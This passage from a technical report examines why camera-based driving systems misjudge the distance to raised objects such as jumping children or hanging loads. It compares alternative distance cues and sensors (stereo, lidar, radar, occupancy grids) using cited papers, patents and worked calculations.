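This is the raised-object formula with e known. If the network correctly estimates that the child's shoes are 35 centimetres above the road, the formula gives 1,000 × 1.05/52.5, or 20 metres, the correct distance. If it has learned to place shoes at height zero every time, it gives 26.7 metres, the same as the old method.

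The height has to be accurate. For a point on the road 20 metres away, a ten-centimetre error changes the estimated distance by 1.4 metres with the example camera, but by only 0.6 metres with a camera 3.14 metres up. This matches the results in *BEVHeight*, whose system roughly equalled a leading depth-based one on nuScenes and clearly beat it on images from a lorry with its camera at 3.14 metres.

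After placing the features in space, many systems add together all those in the same vertical column. *BEVHeight++* (2023), an extension of BEVHeight that also predicts depth, does this before its final layers predict a complete box, including its height. Adding up the column leaves the child in the same map cell, so if the depth was right, the child's position on the map is right too. But the sum may lose the evidence that the child is in the air, unless the features themselves encode it.

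Lidar detectors face the same choice about whether to keep height information. Some divide the scene into pillars that span its full height. *GBlobs* (Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2025) explains that others avoid losing height information by using voxels, which are separate cells at each height. Occupancy grids can keep height in much the same way.

Keeping height brings a different risk, because a detector can learn which heights are normal. Datasets measure height from different places, such as the road in Waymo and the sensor mount in KITTI. Malić and colleagues trained a voxel-based lidar detector on nuScenes and tested it on KITTI. Its score for pedestrians was 18.7 when they aligned the two height scales and 7.7 when they didn't. A version that used the local shape of the points, without their absolute positions, scored 33.2 either way. The test shifted whole scenes rather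 than single people, but it shows that measuring distance directly doesn't guarantee detection. Lidar could accurately measure the distance to a jumping child while the detector failed to recognise a child at that height.

### How rare raised objects are in driving data

Nobody seems to have published a count of people or animals off the ground in KITTI, nuScenes or the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection from Alphabet's self-driving company. These datasets probably contain very few, judging by what is known about them.

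The benchmarks rarely include animals such as kangaroos, whether hopping or standing. KITTI has 80,256 labelled objects, but *Single-Stage Object Detection from Top-View Grid Maps on Custom Sensor Setups* (2020) notes that its benchmark scores only cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Malić and colleagues use the equivalent three classes for Waymo. The nuScenes detection benchmark has ten classes, none of them animals. Researchers often drop animals even when the labels include them. *The Impact of Different Backbone Architecture on Autonomous Vehicle Dataset* (2023) uses nuImages, a related collection of single images, and keeps 135,870 pedestrians for training but removes the animal class because animals occur rarely. *DrivIng* (2026), which introduces a new driving dataset, leaves animals out of its detection tests for the same reason.

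Driving datasets include many people, but a jump is so brief that few labelled frames would capture it. The nuScenes dataset has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, about five and a half hours of driving, labelled twice a second, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). The 35-centimetre hop described earlier lasts 0.53 seconds, so it would appear in one labelled frame, or occasionally two. In at least some of those frames, the child would be only a few centimetres off the ground.

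Driving images are also unusually regular. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) found a correlation of −0.74 between an object's depth and its size in KITTI images, compared with −0.29 in MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. It also found that camera position strongly affects where objects appear in the driving images. Because size, position and depth are so closely linked, a detector can score well without learning to handle objects that don't fit the usual relationship.

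The scoring rules hide some of the remaining errors. To match a predicted box with a labelled one, nuScenes uses only the distance between their centres on the map, with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A detector that puts a jumping child on the road at the right distance therefore scores the same as one that puts the child in the air. KITTI's 3D score includes height, but the predicted box on the road would still overlap the labelled one by 55 per cent, which is enough to count as a match.

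The same proportional error in distance counts less when the child is close. If a detector places the child a third too far away, the error at 20 metres is 6.7 metres, which exceeds all four nuScenes limits. At five metres the error is 1.7 metres, which is within the two looser limits.

An average score can hide a detector's failures on the few pedestrians who are off the ground. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, two of them jumping, and a detector finds 600, including both jumpers. The developers then make it rely more on the ground. It now finds ten more of the people who are standing or walking but misses both jumpers, so the total rises to 608. If the number of false detections stays the same, the score will probably rise too.

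## Detecting a raised object by comparing distance cues

A driving system can't detect from the contact point alone that a child has jumped, because the resulting wrong distance, such as 26.7 metres, is ordinary for a pedestrian. But it can calculate distance from a single camera in several ways, each based on a different assumption. If two of these methods give different distances for the same child, at least one assumption is false.

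The table compares three methods for a person who is really 20 metres from the example camera. The ground method assumes the road is flat and the person is touching it. The size method, Z' = fS/h, assumes here that every pedestrian is 1.7 metres tall. The growth method calculates the time to contact from how fast the person's image grows, then multiplies it by the car's speed. This assumes the person isn't moving along the road.

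| Person | Ground | Size | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult of 1.7 m, standing | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| The same adult, 35 cm up in a jump | 26.7 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| The same adult, standing where the road has climbed 35 cm | 26.7 m | 20 m | 20 m |
| The same adult, walking away at a tenth of the car's speed | 20 m | 20 m | 22.2 m |
| Child of 1.2 m, standing | 20 m | 28.3 m | 20 m |
| The same child, 35 cm up in a jump | 26.7 m | 28.3 m | 20 m |

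Comparing only the ground and size estimates works for the adult but fails for the child. When the child is standing, the two estimates differ by more than eight metres, although the ground estimate is correct. When the child jumps, they are within two metres of each other, and both are wrong. Agreement between two methods is therefore weak evidence that the distance is right.

The jump and the climb give the same three numbers, because height and slope look the same in the image. The ground estimate is wrong in both cases, so a system can set it aside without distinguishing between them.

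### Distance from size

The size and ground methods give nearly the same distance for the jumping child because both overestimate it. The size method multiplies the true distance by 1.7/S, and the ground method multiplies it by C/(C − e). With a 35-centimetre jump and the example camera, the two factors are equal for a child 1.275 metres tall. At the top of the jump, that child's bounding box spans the same image rows as the box of a 1.7-metre adult standing 26.7 metres away.

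How often the size method fails depends on how much people's heights vary. Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi (2019), in *MonoLoco*, calculated the error that would remain if a system measured everyone's image perfectly but assumed one average height. For a person of height S at distance Z, it is

error = Z × |1 − average height/S|

The heights come from a study of 63,000 European adults, in which men averaged 178 centimetres and women 165, with a standard deviation of about seven centimetres for each. *Perceiving Humans* (Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi, 2020), which describes an improved version of the system, gives an expected error of about one metre at 20 metres. That is accurate enough to reveal a 35-centimetre jump by an adult, which adds 6.7 metres to the ground estimate.

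An assumed height of 1.7 metres is not good enough for judging the distance to children. For a child 1.2 metres tall, typically about seven years old, the error is 8.3 metres. The analysis also considers teenagers down to the age of 14, when boys have reached about 90 per cent of their adult height and girls about 95 per cent.

MonoLoco estimates distance from the positions of a person's joints rather than from a fixed height. A separate program locates the joints in the image, and a small neural network turns them into a distance and a range of uncertainty. The joint positions are relative to the person's own centre, so the network can't use the row in which the feet appear. A jump that leaves the body's posture unchanged therefore shouldn't affect its estimate, which makes it suitable for comparison with the ground method. On pedestrians in KITTI's easiest category, its average error was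 0.86 to 0.94 metres, compared with 1.48 metres for MonoDepth, the depth network whose estimates van Dijk and de Croon found to follow the contact point.

A braking function could also use the range of uncertainty to identify doubtful estimates. Bertoni and colleagues checked 1,932 pedestrians and found that 48 per cent were closer than the network predicted, which is the dangerous kind of error. In 89 per cent of those cases, the true distance was still within the predicted range.

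However, these ranges reflect the people in the training images, and KITTI's images all come from one city. *MonStereo* (Bertoni, Kreiss and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that the earlier approach fails for children and very tall people, and that a network trained on KITTI is overconfident about them. It adds that any single-camera distance for a child will either fail or depend entirely on the ground. A single-camera estimate would therefore fail for a child in mid-jump, who isn't touching the ground.

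To fix this, they created artificial sets of joints for people between 1.2 and 2 metres tall. This reduced the average error in KITTI's easiest category from 0.51 to 0.29 metres. But the system had two cameras, and much of the benefit came from learning to rely on the second when height was unreliable. The artificial children also had adult proportions, although real children have larger heads relative to their bodies.

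More recent body models haven't solved the problem. *MetricPose* (2026) placed a simulated person 1.12 metres tall at distances of two to five metres from a camera. At five metres, SAM 3D Body, a model that reconstructs a person's body from one image, was wrong by more than four metres on average. Assuming a height of 1.7 metres would have given an error of 2.6 metres. Extra training reduced the model's error to about 3.6 metres, and information about the ground reduced it to between 0.8 and 1.6 metres, depending on camera height. Ground information is thus most valuable for short people, so losing it in a jump is more serious for a child than for an adult.

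A system can detect the jump without guessing the child's height by checking whether the height it calculates stays constant. The ground method gives a person's height as hC/y. For the standing child, that is 60 × 1.4/70, or 1.2 metres. At the top of the jump, it is 60 × 1.4/52.5, or 1.6 metres. If the calculated height rises by 40 centimetres and falls back within half a second, the child has almost certainly left the ground.

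A half-degree dip of the car's nose also increases the child's calculated height, to 1.37 metres, but it does the same for every other pedestrian and vehicle in view. The check fails if the object's height above the road never changes. A child on an adult's hip, 80 centimetres up, would have a calculated height of 2.8 metres in every frame. That is implausible for a child, but a system could detect the error only if it had classified the object as a child.

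### A test on hidden pedestrians

The closest published test of this principle concerns pedestrians who are partly hidden rather than raised. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) compared the distance estimated from box height with the distance from Depth Anything V2. If the detector draws the box around the whole person, including the hidden part, an obstacle in front doesn't change the box-height estimate. But Depth Anything V2 measures the distance to the nearest surface inside the box, which often belongs to the obstacle. In one KITTI image, box height gave 10.5 metres and Depth Anything V2 gave 10.7 metres for a visible pedestrian. For a partly hidden one, they gave 20.8 and 13.6 metres.

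The score is the smallest depth inside the box multiplied by the height of the box in pixels. A low score suggests that something is hiding the person. The focal length and the assumed height would multiply every score by the same number, so leaving them out doesn't change the ranking. A heavily hidden pedestrian scored lower than a fully visible one 91 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Hidden pedestrians in KITTI also tend to be farther away, but the result held within separate distance bands, so the score wasn't just measuring distance.

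Heavy occlusion typically lowered the score by about 31 per cent, and a jump should raise it by a similar amount. If a depth network follows the contact point, a 35-centimetre jump raises the score by 33 per cent. This would stand out clearly among adults, since the heights of visible pedestrians varied by only about 6 per cent.

Children are again the difficult case. A fully visible child of 1.2 metres scores about 30 per cent lower than a 1.7-metre adult, which is similar to the score of a mostly hidden adult. When the child jumps, the score rises to within 6 per cent of the adult's and so looks normal.

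The direction of the disagreement mattered as much as its size. When Onyenweaku and colleagues ignored the direction, accuracy fell from 91 to 87 per cent, and to 47 per cent when they also made the depth network's distances 25 per cent too large. But the direction alone can't identify a jump, because the depth estimate was the larger of the two for 44 per cent of ordinary visible pedestrians. A system would need a threshold, and thresholds are harder to transfer between cameras. On a recording from the team's own low-mounted robot, a version with a threshold did no better than flagging the smallest boxes. The team didn't test raised people, and KITTI has no posture labels that would have allowed a check.

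### Growth in image size

Time to contact can be calculated from image growth without knowing the person's height or where they meet the ground, so the growth column stays correct for both the jump and the child. In the first tenth of a second of the hop described earlier, the car closes from 20 metres to 19. The child's image grows from 60 pixels to 63.2, which gives a time to contact of 1.9 seconds. Meanwhile, the ground estimate rises from 20 metres to 22.4, as if the child were moving away.

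An object of fixed size can't recede while its image grows. If the ground estimates show it receding while its image grows, that is stronger evidence that it has left the ground than a difference between two distance estimates. As the object comes down, the ground estimates err the other way and show it approaching too fast. Over the last 0.13 seconds of the hop, they imply a collision in about 0.4 seconds, while the image growth gives the correct 1.5 seconds.

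The method works only if the body keeps its shape, and jumping changes it. If the child lost six centimetres of height in the first tenth of a second, the image would not grow at all. Suppose the child prepares to jump by bending from 1.2 metres to one metre in 0.2 seconds, as the car closes from 20 metres to 18. The image shrinks from 60 pixels to 55.6, so the child seems to recede. If the child straightens up over the next 0.2 seconds, the image grows to 75 pixels and the time to contact is calculated as 0.6 seconds instead of 1.6.

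Measuring only the torso avoids most of this. For a simple method to compare with MonoLoco, Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi looked for the body segment that varied least between people and chose the distance from shoulder to hip, which averages about 50 centimetres. This distance also stays nearly the same when the knees bend, though not when the person leans forward. But at 20 metres, the torso of a child 1.2 metres tall covers only about 17 pixels and grows by less than one pixel in a tenth of a second. It grows by nearly six pixels in half a second, which is enough to measure, but the hop is almost over by then.

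### Motion relative to the road

As a car drives forward, marks on the road move down the image predictably. All the points on an upright object are at about the same distance, so its image expands evenly. On the road, points higher in the image are farther away, so they move more slowly than they would on an upright object. A system can therefore test whether a patch of the image moves like road or like an upright object.

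Kario, Baba and Dagan (2023), in *Systems and Methods for Augmenting Upright Object Detection*, a Mobileye patent, use this test to prevent false alarms. A steep stretch of road can produce image motion similar to that of an upright object, and the patent shows a painted diamond on a climb that a detector had mistaken for an obstacle. When another part of the system reports a possible upright object, the method

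1. takes the same area from an earlier frame and redraws it as it should look now if it were level road, using the car's own movement;
2. divides the area into small patches and searches for each one in the current frame;
3. fits a road surface to the movement of the patches that it finds, allowing the road to slope;
4. cancels the report if the fitted surface is a plausible road, and otherwise lets it stand.

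If the method can't find enough patches to be sure, it also keeps the reported obstacle. It doesn't count a fitted surface as road if the surface is steeper than a set maximum, which can depend on the car's location. Level road is easy to distinguish from an upright object, but according to the patent, even a 12-degree change in gradient produces motion that is hard to tell from an upright object's once noise is included.

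This test doesn't depend on the object touching the road, so it wouldn't reject a child for being in the air. But the child may cover too few pixels for the test to work. The patent's example patches are 13 pixels square, and the method typically uses between 10 and 75 of them. A child who covers 60 by 20 pixels has room for only four, one above the other, unless they overlap. The method also doesn't calculate how high an object is above the road, and the patent doesn't discuss raised objects.

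The same kind of motion could also reveal height. For example, a load might hang 20 metres ahead with its lower edge 1.2 metres above the road. The edge is ten rows below the horizon in the image, so the ground method places it 140 metres away. After the car drives five metres, the edge is 13.3 rows below the horizon. A mark on the road that started 140 metres away would be only 10.4 rows below, so the edge can't be on the road at that distance.

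For a child at the top of a jump, driving one metre produces a difference of only 0.7 rows. The jump itself is much easier to see, because in its first tenth of a second the child's shoes move up by 7.5 rows while a mark on the road directly beneath them moves down by 3.7 rows.

*System and Method for Camera-Based Detection of Object Heights* (Theodosis and Jeromin, 2020), a patent of the electric-car company Faraday & Future, describes a parking system that calculates height from motion. Its camera sits above the car's doors and looks down at the road. Surfaces closer to the camera move faster through the image, so the top of a kerb moves faster than the road, and an object on the kerb moves faster still. The system compares this motion with how fast the road should move at the car's current speed and converts any difference into a height.

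To a camera pointing straight down from 1.4 metres, a surface 35 centimetres above the road would appear to move a third faster than the road. The ratio of the two speeds, C/(C − e), is also the factor by which the ground method overestimates the distance of a jumping child. Comparing speeds is harder with a forward-facing camera, because the speed of a point then depends on its distance ahead as well as its height. The comparison also assumes the object is stationary.

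### Shadows, joints and bouncing

When the sun is high, a jumping child's shadow on the road gives nearly the correct distance, which is 20 metres in the example. The shoes appear 17.5 rows above the shadow, so their height is 17.5 × 20/1,000 = 0.35 metres, or 35 centimetres. With the sun at 45 degrees, the shadow of the shoes shifts by only 35 centimetres along the road, but at ten degrees it shifts by two metres. On an overcast day or at night, there may be no usable shadow.

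Locating a person's ankles could help a system tell whether the feet are raised or hidden. If the ankles are visible with open road beneath them, the person is probably in the air. If the system finds the hips and knees but no ankles, something is probably hiding them. Locating the ankles would also show where a pogo stick rider's feet are when the bounding box doesn't include the stick.

An unusual posture may also make an estimate less certain. When Bertoni and colleagues rearranged a standing person's joints to imitate someone lying on the ground, MonoLoco's range of uncertainty widened enough to include the true distance. But this was a single example, and a pogo rider's posture is close to that of someone standing.

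A person's joints are hard to locate at long range. *Pedestrian Environment Model for Automated Driving* (2023) reports that its joint detector found people only up to about 25 metres away. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers that distance in 1.8 seconds. At 100 kilometres per hour, it needs more than twice that distance to stop, even when braking at seven metres per second squared.

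A pogo stick rider's head and feet rise and fall together at regular intervals, while the parked cars beside the rider stay still. A driving system can use this to distinguish bouncing from the pitching of its own car, which moves everything in the image. But the system has to see at least two bounces to tell that they are regular. If each bounce takes three-quarters of a second, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 21 metres during two bounces, farther than the distance to the child in the example.

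The evidence that carmakers use any of these signs is uneven:

| Sign | Where it is documented |
|---|---|
| Distance from size | Research papers, and Mobileye's 2012 patent, which learns each vehicle's width |
| Growth in image size | The camera-based collision-alert system published in 2011 |
| Motion relative to the road | Patents, including those by Kario and colleagues and by Theodosis and Jeromin |
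| Position of the joints | On Waymo's vehicles, for predicting behaviour |
| Gap above the shadow, regular bouncing | Apparently in no published driving system |

A patent shows what a company wanted to protect, but doesn't establish what its cars do. The clearest statement about vehicles on the road is Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving*, which explains that the company's cars use lidar and other sensors to locate people's joints in three dimensions in real time. This helps predict what people will do next, such as whether someone at a kerb is about to cross. Waymo also mentions recognising a person from a single visible leg or arm, but doesn't mention checking whether anyone's feet are on the ground.

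### NVIDIA's safety bounds

The NVIDIA patent by Yang and colleagues also compares two sources of distance, but it responds to disagreement by changing one of them. Its neural network sometimes makes large mistakes. For example, when the small box of a distant car overlaps the large box of a near one, the network may give both the same distance. The system therefore calculates a smallest and largest plausible distance for each object:

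1. It follows the ray from the camera through a point on the bounding box, usually the middle of its bottom edge.
2. It imagines the steepest rising road and the steepest falling road that the car could meet, based on regulations for road gradients.
3. The ray meets the rising road first, which gives the minimum distance, and the falling road later, which gives the maximum.
4. If the network's distance is below the minimum, the system replaces it with the minimum. If it is above the maximum, the system uses the maximum. Otherwise the distance stays as it is.

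The imagined roads can curve, but the patent also offers a simpler version in which each is a straight line starting on the ground at the car. A distance limit caps both bounds because the ray may never meet the falling road. Yang and colleagues note that the slope of the rising road needs careful tuning. If it is too steep, the minimum becomes too small to catch many errors, and if it is too shallow, the system rejects correct distances to nearby objects.

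The method removes the assumption that the road is flat but keeps the assumption that the bottom of the box is on it. The patent doesn't work out what this does to a raised object. The following calculation is therefore not from the patent, and it uses the simplest case, a straight road rising at slope s from the point below the camera. The ray through the object's lowest visible point falls by (C − e)/Z for each metre travelled, while the road rises by s. They meet at

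minimum distance = C/(s + (C − e)/Z) = ZC/(C − e + sZ)

With e at zero, this is always less than Z, so a correct estimate for a standing person survives. It exceeds Z when e is greater than sZ, or

e/Z > s

In that case, the bounds replace a correct distance with a larger one. For the child 35 centimetres up at 20 metres, e/Z is 1.75 per cent. If the steepest permitted slope is 1 per cent, the minimum distance is 28/1.25, or 22.4 metres, and the system raises the correct estimate of 20 metres to that minimum. If the limit is 6 per cent, the minimum is 12.4 metres and the system keeps the correct estimate.

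The patent gives no figure for the limit, but one per cent would be unusually strict. With a more realistic limit, the system protects the jumping child at most distances but not objects that hang higher. The table shows the distance the system would use if the network's own estimate were exactly right.

| Object | True distance | With a 1% limit | With a 6% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, 35 cm up in a jump | 20 m | 22.4 m | 20 m |
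| The same child | 10 m | 12.2 m | 10 m |
| The same child | 5 m | 6.4 m | 5.2 m |
| Load with its lower edge at 1.2 m | 20 m | 70 m | 20 m |
| The same load | 10 m | 46.7 m | 17.5 m |
| The same load | 5 m | 28 m | 14 m |

The proportional error for the load grows as the car approaches. With a 6 per cent limit, the bounds do not change a correct estimate at 20 metres but nearly triple it at 5 metres. A system that followed the patent claim using these bounds would brake late for hanging loads, even if its network had learned to handle them.

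For raised objects, the road-based bounds can make a correct distance worse, and they can't correct the usual error, which comes from relying on the contact point. A network that makes this error places the jumping child at 26.7 metres, where the ray would meet a flat road. This distance is always within the bounds because a flat road lies between the steepest rise and the steepest fall.

The comparison in step 4 could help detect raised objects. If the network estimates 20 metres and the minimum is 22.4 metres, either the network is wrong or the object isn't on the road. The system in the patent always treats the network's estimate as wrong. It could instead flag the object as possibly raised and keep both distances.

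The patent also describes a second way to set bounds on distance, which doesn't use the road. For an object of fixed height, distance is proportional to 1/h, where h is the height of its bounding box in the image. As the car approaches, the system records the network's distance and h, then fits a straight line between distance and 1/h. The slope gives the object's real height. Once it has enough samples, the system can calculate a distance from each new box and set bounds at a fixed margin on either side. It adjusts network distances that fall outside these bounds and uses those inside to keep refining the fit.

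Suppose the child stands still while the car approaches from 40 metres away to 20, and the network's distances are correct. The box grows from 30 pixels to 60, and the fit gives a height of 1.2 metres. When the child then jumps, the box is still 60 pixels high, so the expected distance is still 20 metres. With a margin of 10 per cent, the bounds are 18 and 22 metres. If the network placed the child at 26.7 metres, the upper bound would reduce that estimate to 22. These bounds correct most of the error that the road-based bounds allow, and calculating them doesn't require knowing the child's height in advance.

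The bounds depend on the child standing on the ground long enough for the system to learn the child's height. If the network overestimates the distance by the same proportion in every frame, as it might for a child on someone's hip, the fitted height is too large by that proportion and the wrong distance falls within the bounds. Mobileye's method of learning a vehicle's width has the same weakness. Crouching causes a different error. If a child 18 metres away crouches to a height of one metre, the expected distance rises to 21.6 metres, and the lower bound of 19.4 metres would replace the correct distance.

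The patent allows a system to use both kinds of bounds but doesn't specify what it should do if they conflict. If the child is 20 metres away and 35 centimetres off the ground, and the slope limit is 1 per cent, the road-based bounds put the child at least 22.4 metres away and the box-based bounds at most 22 metres away. No distance satisfies both, which a system could treat as evidence that the child has left the road. With a 6 per cent limit, the two ranges overlap, so comparing them doesn't reveal the jump.

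## Measuring distance without relying on the ground

A second camera, a lidar or a radar can measure the distance to a jumping child without any information about the road. None of the three calculations contains e, the height of the child's shoes above the road, so the jump causes no error. The sensors make other kinds of error, and the table compares illustrative examples of these with the error that a 35-centimetre jump causes in the ground method.

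| Method | Source of the error | Error at 20 m | Error at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground method | Child 35 cm up in a jump | 6.7 m | 20 m |
| Two cameras, 30 cm apart | Images matched a quarter of a pixel wrongly | 0.3 m | 3 m |
| Lidar | Echo timed 0.2 nanoseconds late | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| Radar | Range wrong by half of a 30 cm step | 15 cm | 15 cm |

These figures assume that the system has already found the child in the sensor's data. Finding the child may rely on assumptions about the ground, even though measuring the distance doesn't need them.

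### Stereo cameras

A stereo system measures d, the shift in pixels between an object's positions in the images from two side-by-side cameras. Seen from above, the rays form the same similar triangles as in the ground method, with B, the distance between the cameras, in place of the camera height:

Z = fB/d

Differentiating this as before gives

error per pixel ≈ Z²/(fB)

As with the ground method, the error grows with the square of the distance, but the error per pixel is larger because a car's cameras are usually closer to each other than to the road. In the earlier example, with cameras 30 centimetres apart, a one-pixel error changes the estimate by 1.3 metres at a distance of 20 metres, compared with 0.3 metres for the ground method. At 60 metres, the shift between the two images is only five pixels, and a system that measures four will place the child at 75 metres.

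Stereo compensates by measuring more precisely. A stereo program can compare all the pixels that show the child, about 1,200 at 20 metres, while the ground method depends on one edge. The program can therefore find the shift between the two images to a fraction of a pixel. Pitch hardly affects this measurement because it moves both images by the same amount. But if one camera turns sideways by 0.06 degrees relative to the other, the shift changes by a whole pixel.

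*Detecting Pedestrians with Stereo Vision*, by Howard, Matthies and colleagues, describes a system that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed for an unmanned ground vehicle. Its cameras were 50 centimetres apart and produced images 1,024 pixels wide covering 60 degrees, so an error of one pixel in matching the two images changed the estimated distance by about 0.9 metres at 20 metres and 8.1 metres at 60. The system sorts the measured points into a map seen from above and searches for places where their heights vary widely, which indicates an upright surface, rather than looking for a contact point with the ground. The map's cells get longer with distance as the error grows, which keeps the points from a distant pedestrian together. In about 500 hand-labelled images, the search found 90 per cent of pedestrians within 25 metres and 85 per cent of those within 45.

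A jump should hardly affect this search, because it raises all of the child's points together and leaves their spread unchanged. The child's size is more of a problem. The system's simplest classifier uses the spread of the points to decide whether an upright object is a person, and for people the vertical standard deviation was close to 50 centimetres. That is about right for a 1.7-metre adult whose points are evenly spaced, but for a 1.2-metre child it would be 35 centimetres. The system could therefore measure the child's distance correctly and still not recognise the child as a pedestrian.

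Stereo matching would probably miss the tube of a pogo stick, because the program compares patches seven or nine pixels across and the tube is 1.5 pixels wide at 20 metres. Missing the tube matters much less here than in the ground method, since the rider's body is enough to give the distance.

### Lidar

A lidar sends out a pulse of laser light and times the echo. The distance is half the time multiplied by the speed of light, because the pulse travels there and back. An echo from a child 20 metres away returns after 133 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), and one from 60 metres returns after 400. Each nanosecond of timing error changes the measured distance by about 15 centimetres at either range.

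An ordinary lidar calculates the range rate by subtracting distances, but its distances are much more accurate than those from the ground method. A three-centimetre error in one of two scans a tenth of a second apart changes the range rate by only 0.3 metres per second. Newer designs measure speed as well as distance. *CES 2021* (Schultz, 2021), a live blog of a presentation by Mobileye's Amnon Shashua, describes one that varies the frequency of its light instead of sending pulses.

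The number of points on the child falls with distance. If neighbouring laser beams are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions, they are seven centimetres apart at 20 metres, and about 100 of them hit a child 1.2 metres tall and 40 centimetres wide. At 60 metres, only about 11 do. The measured distance remains accurate, but the software has much less evidence that the object is a child.

Many of the points in a lidar scan lie on the road, so some programs remove those first and group the remaining points into objects. Feraco, of the Politecnico di Torino, describes an electric racing car whose software filters out the ground this way. A simple filter that fits a plane to the road and deletes every point less than 20 centimetres above it will also delete a piece of debris 15 centimetres high. If a person is lying on the road, the filter may delete the legs but keep the chest and a raised knee,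 which the program could then treat as two small objects.

Jumping causes an error in the ground method, but it helps keep a child from being deleted by this filter. The filter removes the lowest 20 centimetres of a standing child, including the shoes, but no part of a child who is 35 centimetres off the ground. It can still fail if it assumes that the road is flat. Suppose the road is level for ten metres and then falls at 2 per cent. At 60 metres, the road is a metre below the fitted plane, so a 1.2-metre child standing there reaches only 20 centimetres above the plane, and the filter deletes nearly all of the child. Fitting the road in small pieces reduces this risk.

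A neural network that finds objects directly in the lidar points doesn't need a ground filter. But it can learn which heights are normal, as Malić and colleagues found when they tested a detector on data with a different height scale.

### Radar

A radar measures distance from the delay of a radio echo. Car radars usually transmit a signal whose frequency rises steadily, so the difference between the outgoing and returning frequencies gives the delay. The wider the band of frequencies the radar sweeps through, the closer together in range two objects can be and still be separated. A 500-megahertz sweep can separate objects 30 centimetres apart in range, whether they are 20 or 60 metres away.

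Radar also measures the range rate directly, because movement towards the radar raises the frequency of the echo. At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radars, a closing speed of ten metres per second raises it by about 5,100 hertz. Only movement along the line of sight has this effect. When the child takes off at 2.6 metres per second, 20 metres away, she moves almost at right angles to that line, so the measured range rate changes by only a few centimetres per second. The same take-off adds 37 metres per second to the range rate calculated by the ground method.

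People are harder for radar to detect than vehicles because they reflect less. The echo also weakens with the fourth power of distance, since the waves spread out on the way there and again on the way back. An echo from 60 metres is therefore 81 times weaker than one from 20. In an example the Edge AI and Vision Alliance takes from a 2009 conference paper on a radar simulator, a lorry's echo almost hides that of a pedestrian at about the same distance, 15 metres.

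Part of the problem is that a strong echo produces weaker false ones, called side lobes, around it. According to Schultz, Mobileye wanted to increase the gap between an echo and its side lobes from 25 decibels, a factor of about 300, to 40 decibels, a factor of 10,000. If a lorry's echo is 1,000 times as strong as the child's, its side lobes could hide the child with a 25-decibel gap but not with a 40-decibel one.

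Isse (2020) explains in *Multiple Computer Vision Engines*, a VSI Labs article, that most older radars also had no vertical resolution, so they couldn't distinguish a lorry's trailer across the road from a billboard above it. Isse connects this with fatal crashes in 2016 and 2019 in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a trailer. The ground method would also have trouble with such a trailer. If the trailer is 20 metres away and its lower edge is 1.1 metres above the road, the method gives a distance of 93 metres. But Isse had no inside knowledge of how Autopilot estimated distance, so the crashes aren't evidence of that error.

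A radar that doesn't measure height can give the right distance to a hanging load but can't show whether the car will fit underneath. The system has to assume that the echo comes from road level, use a camera to decide, or ignore the echo. A system that ignores stationary echoes to avoid braking for bridges could also ignore a child hopping on the spot, because the child isn't moving along the road.

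AEEmobility's *Mobileye* reports that Mobileye's newer imaging radar has better vertical resolution and can recognise a stationary vehicle under a bridge. At 60 metres, a bridge five metres up is nearly five degrees above the road, but a 35-centimetre jump raises the child by only a third of a degree. A radar that can separate the bridge from the vehicle may therefore be unable to detect the jump, though it will still give the right distance.

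### Occupancy grids

After measuring a distance, a system also needs to represent what is there. An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and marks each as filled or free, regardless of what fills it. This describes a hanging load better than a box standing on a flat map does. Lidar can measure directly which cells are filled, but Tesla built its grid from camera images alone.

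Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla's Autopilot team explained the reasons in a 2022 workshop talk Elluswamy (2022), in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote*. Tesla had first labelled each pixel as drivable or not. When the system converted these labels into positions in space, a few pixels near the horizon had a huge influence on the result, much as a one-pixel error does in the ground method at long range. The labels also contained too little 3D structure to describe overhanging obstacles.

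A depth network was another possibility, but Elluswamy said its results became inconsistent at longer distances, so straight walls came out wavy. At the edges of a vehicle, the predicted depth could change smoothly into that of the background, leaving false surfaces in between. Each camera also produced its own depth map, and the maps were hard to combine into one consistent scene.

The grid was also meant to handle objects that didn't fit a category. One pickup truck looked like a fence, and Tesla's network for moving objects recognised it while it was driving but not after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes. A crouching pedestrian could look like a pile of rubbish from far away. With a grid, the system can avoid such an object without first identifying it.

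The network described in the talk

1. receives images from eight cameras around the car, at 36 frames per second, and extracts visual features from each;
2. takes positions in space and, for each one, gathers relevant features from all the images;
3. aligns the results from several moments in one coordinate system;
4. outputs the probability that each cell is filled, and how its contents are moving.

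For a load hanging 1.2 metres above the road, the cells below the load would be free and those at its height filled. Planning software could then compare the gap with the height of the car. The grid can also represent the shape of a vehicle with projecting parts, which a plain box can't. Elluswamy showed clips of the network detecting a rubbish bin that flew out in front of the car and a strange-looking vehicle whose type Tesla's other network couldn't identify. The clips were selected, and the talk gave no distance errors in metres.

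*Occ3D* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) provides measurements for other camera-based grids. Its correct answers come from lidar scans in nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. A program combined scans from many moments to get more points, aligning moving objects by their labelled boxes, and filled the remaining holes with reconstructed surfaces. It then traced the laser rays and marked each cell as occupied if it reflected a ray, free if a ray passed through it, and unobserved otherwise. Finally, it used labelled images to trim objects that had come out too large.

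This process works less well for some of the objects that a grid is meant to help with. Tian and colleagues point out that running animals may have no labelled boxes, and without them the program can't align the scans, so the animal becomes blurred. A hopping kangaroo could therefore have an inaccurate shape in the training data. People who swing their arms cause a smaller version of the same problem.

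The table gives the scores of CTF-Occ, the network Tian and colleagues developed. The score for each class is the number of cells that both the network and the labels assign to that class, as a percentage of the cells that either assigns to it. General objects are those outside the usual categories.

| Class | nuScenes | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 53.3 | 68.0 |
| Cars (nuScenes) or vehicles (Waymo) | 42.2 | 28.1 |
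| Pedestrians | 22.7 | 8.2 |
| General objects | 8.1 | 6.3 |
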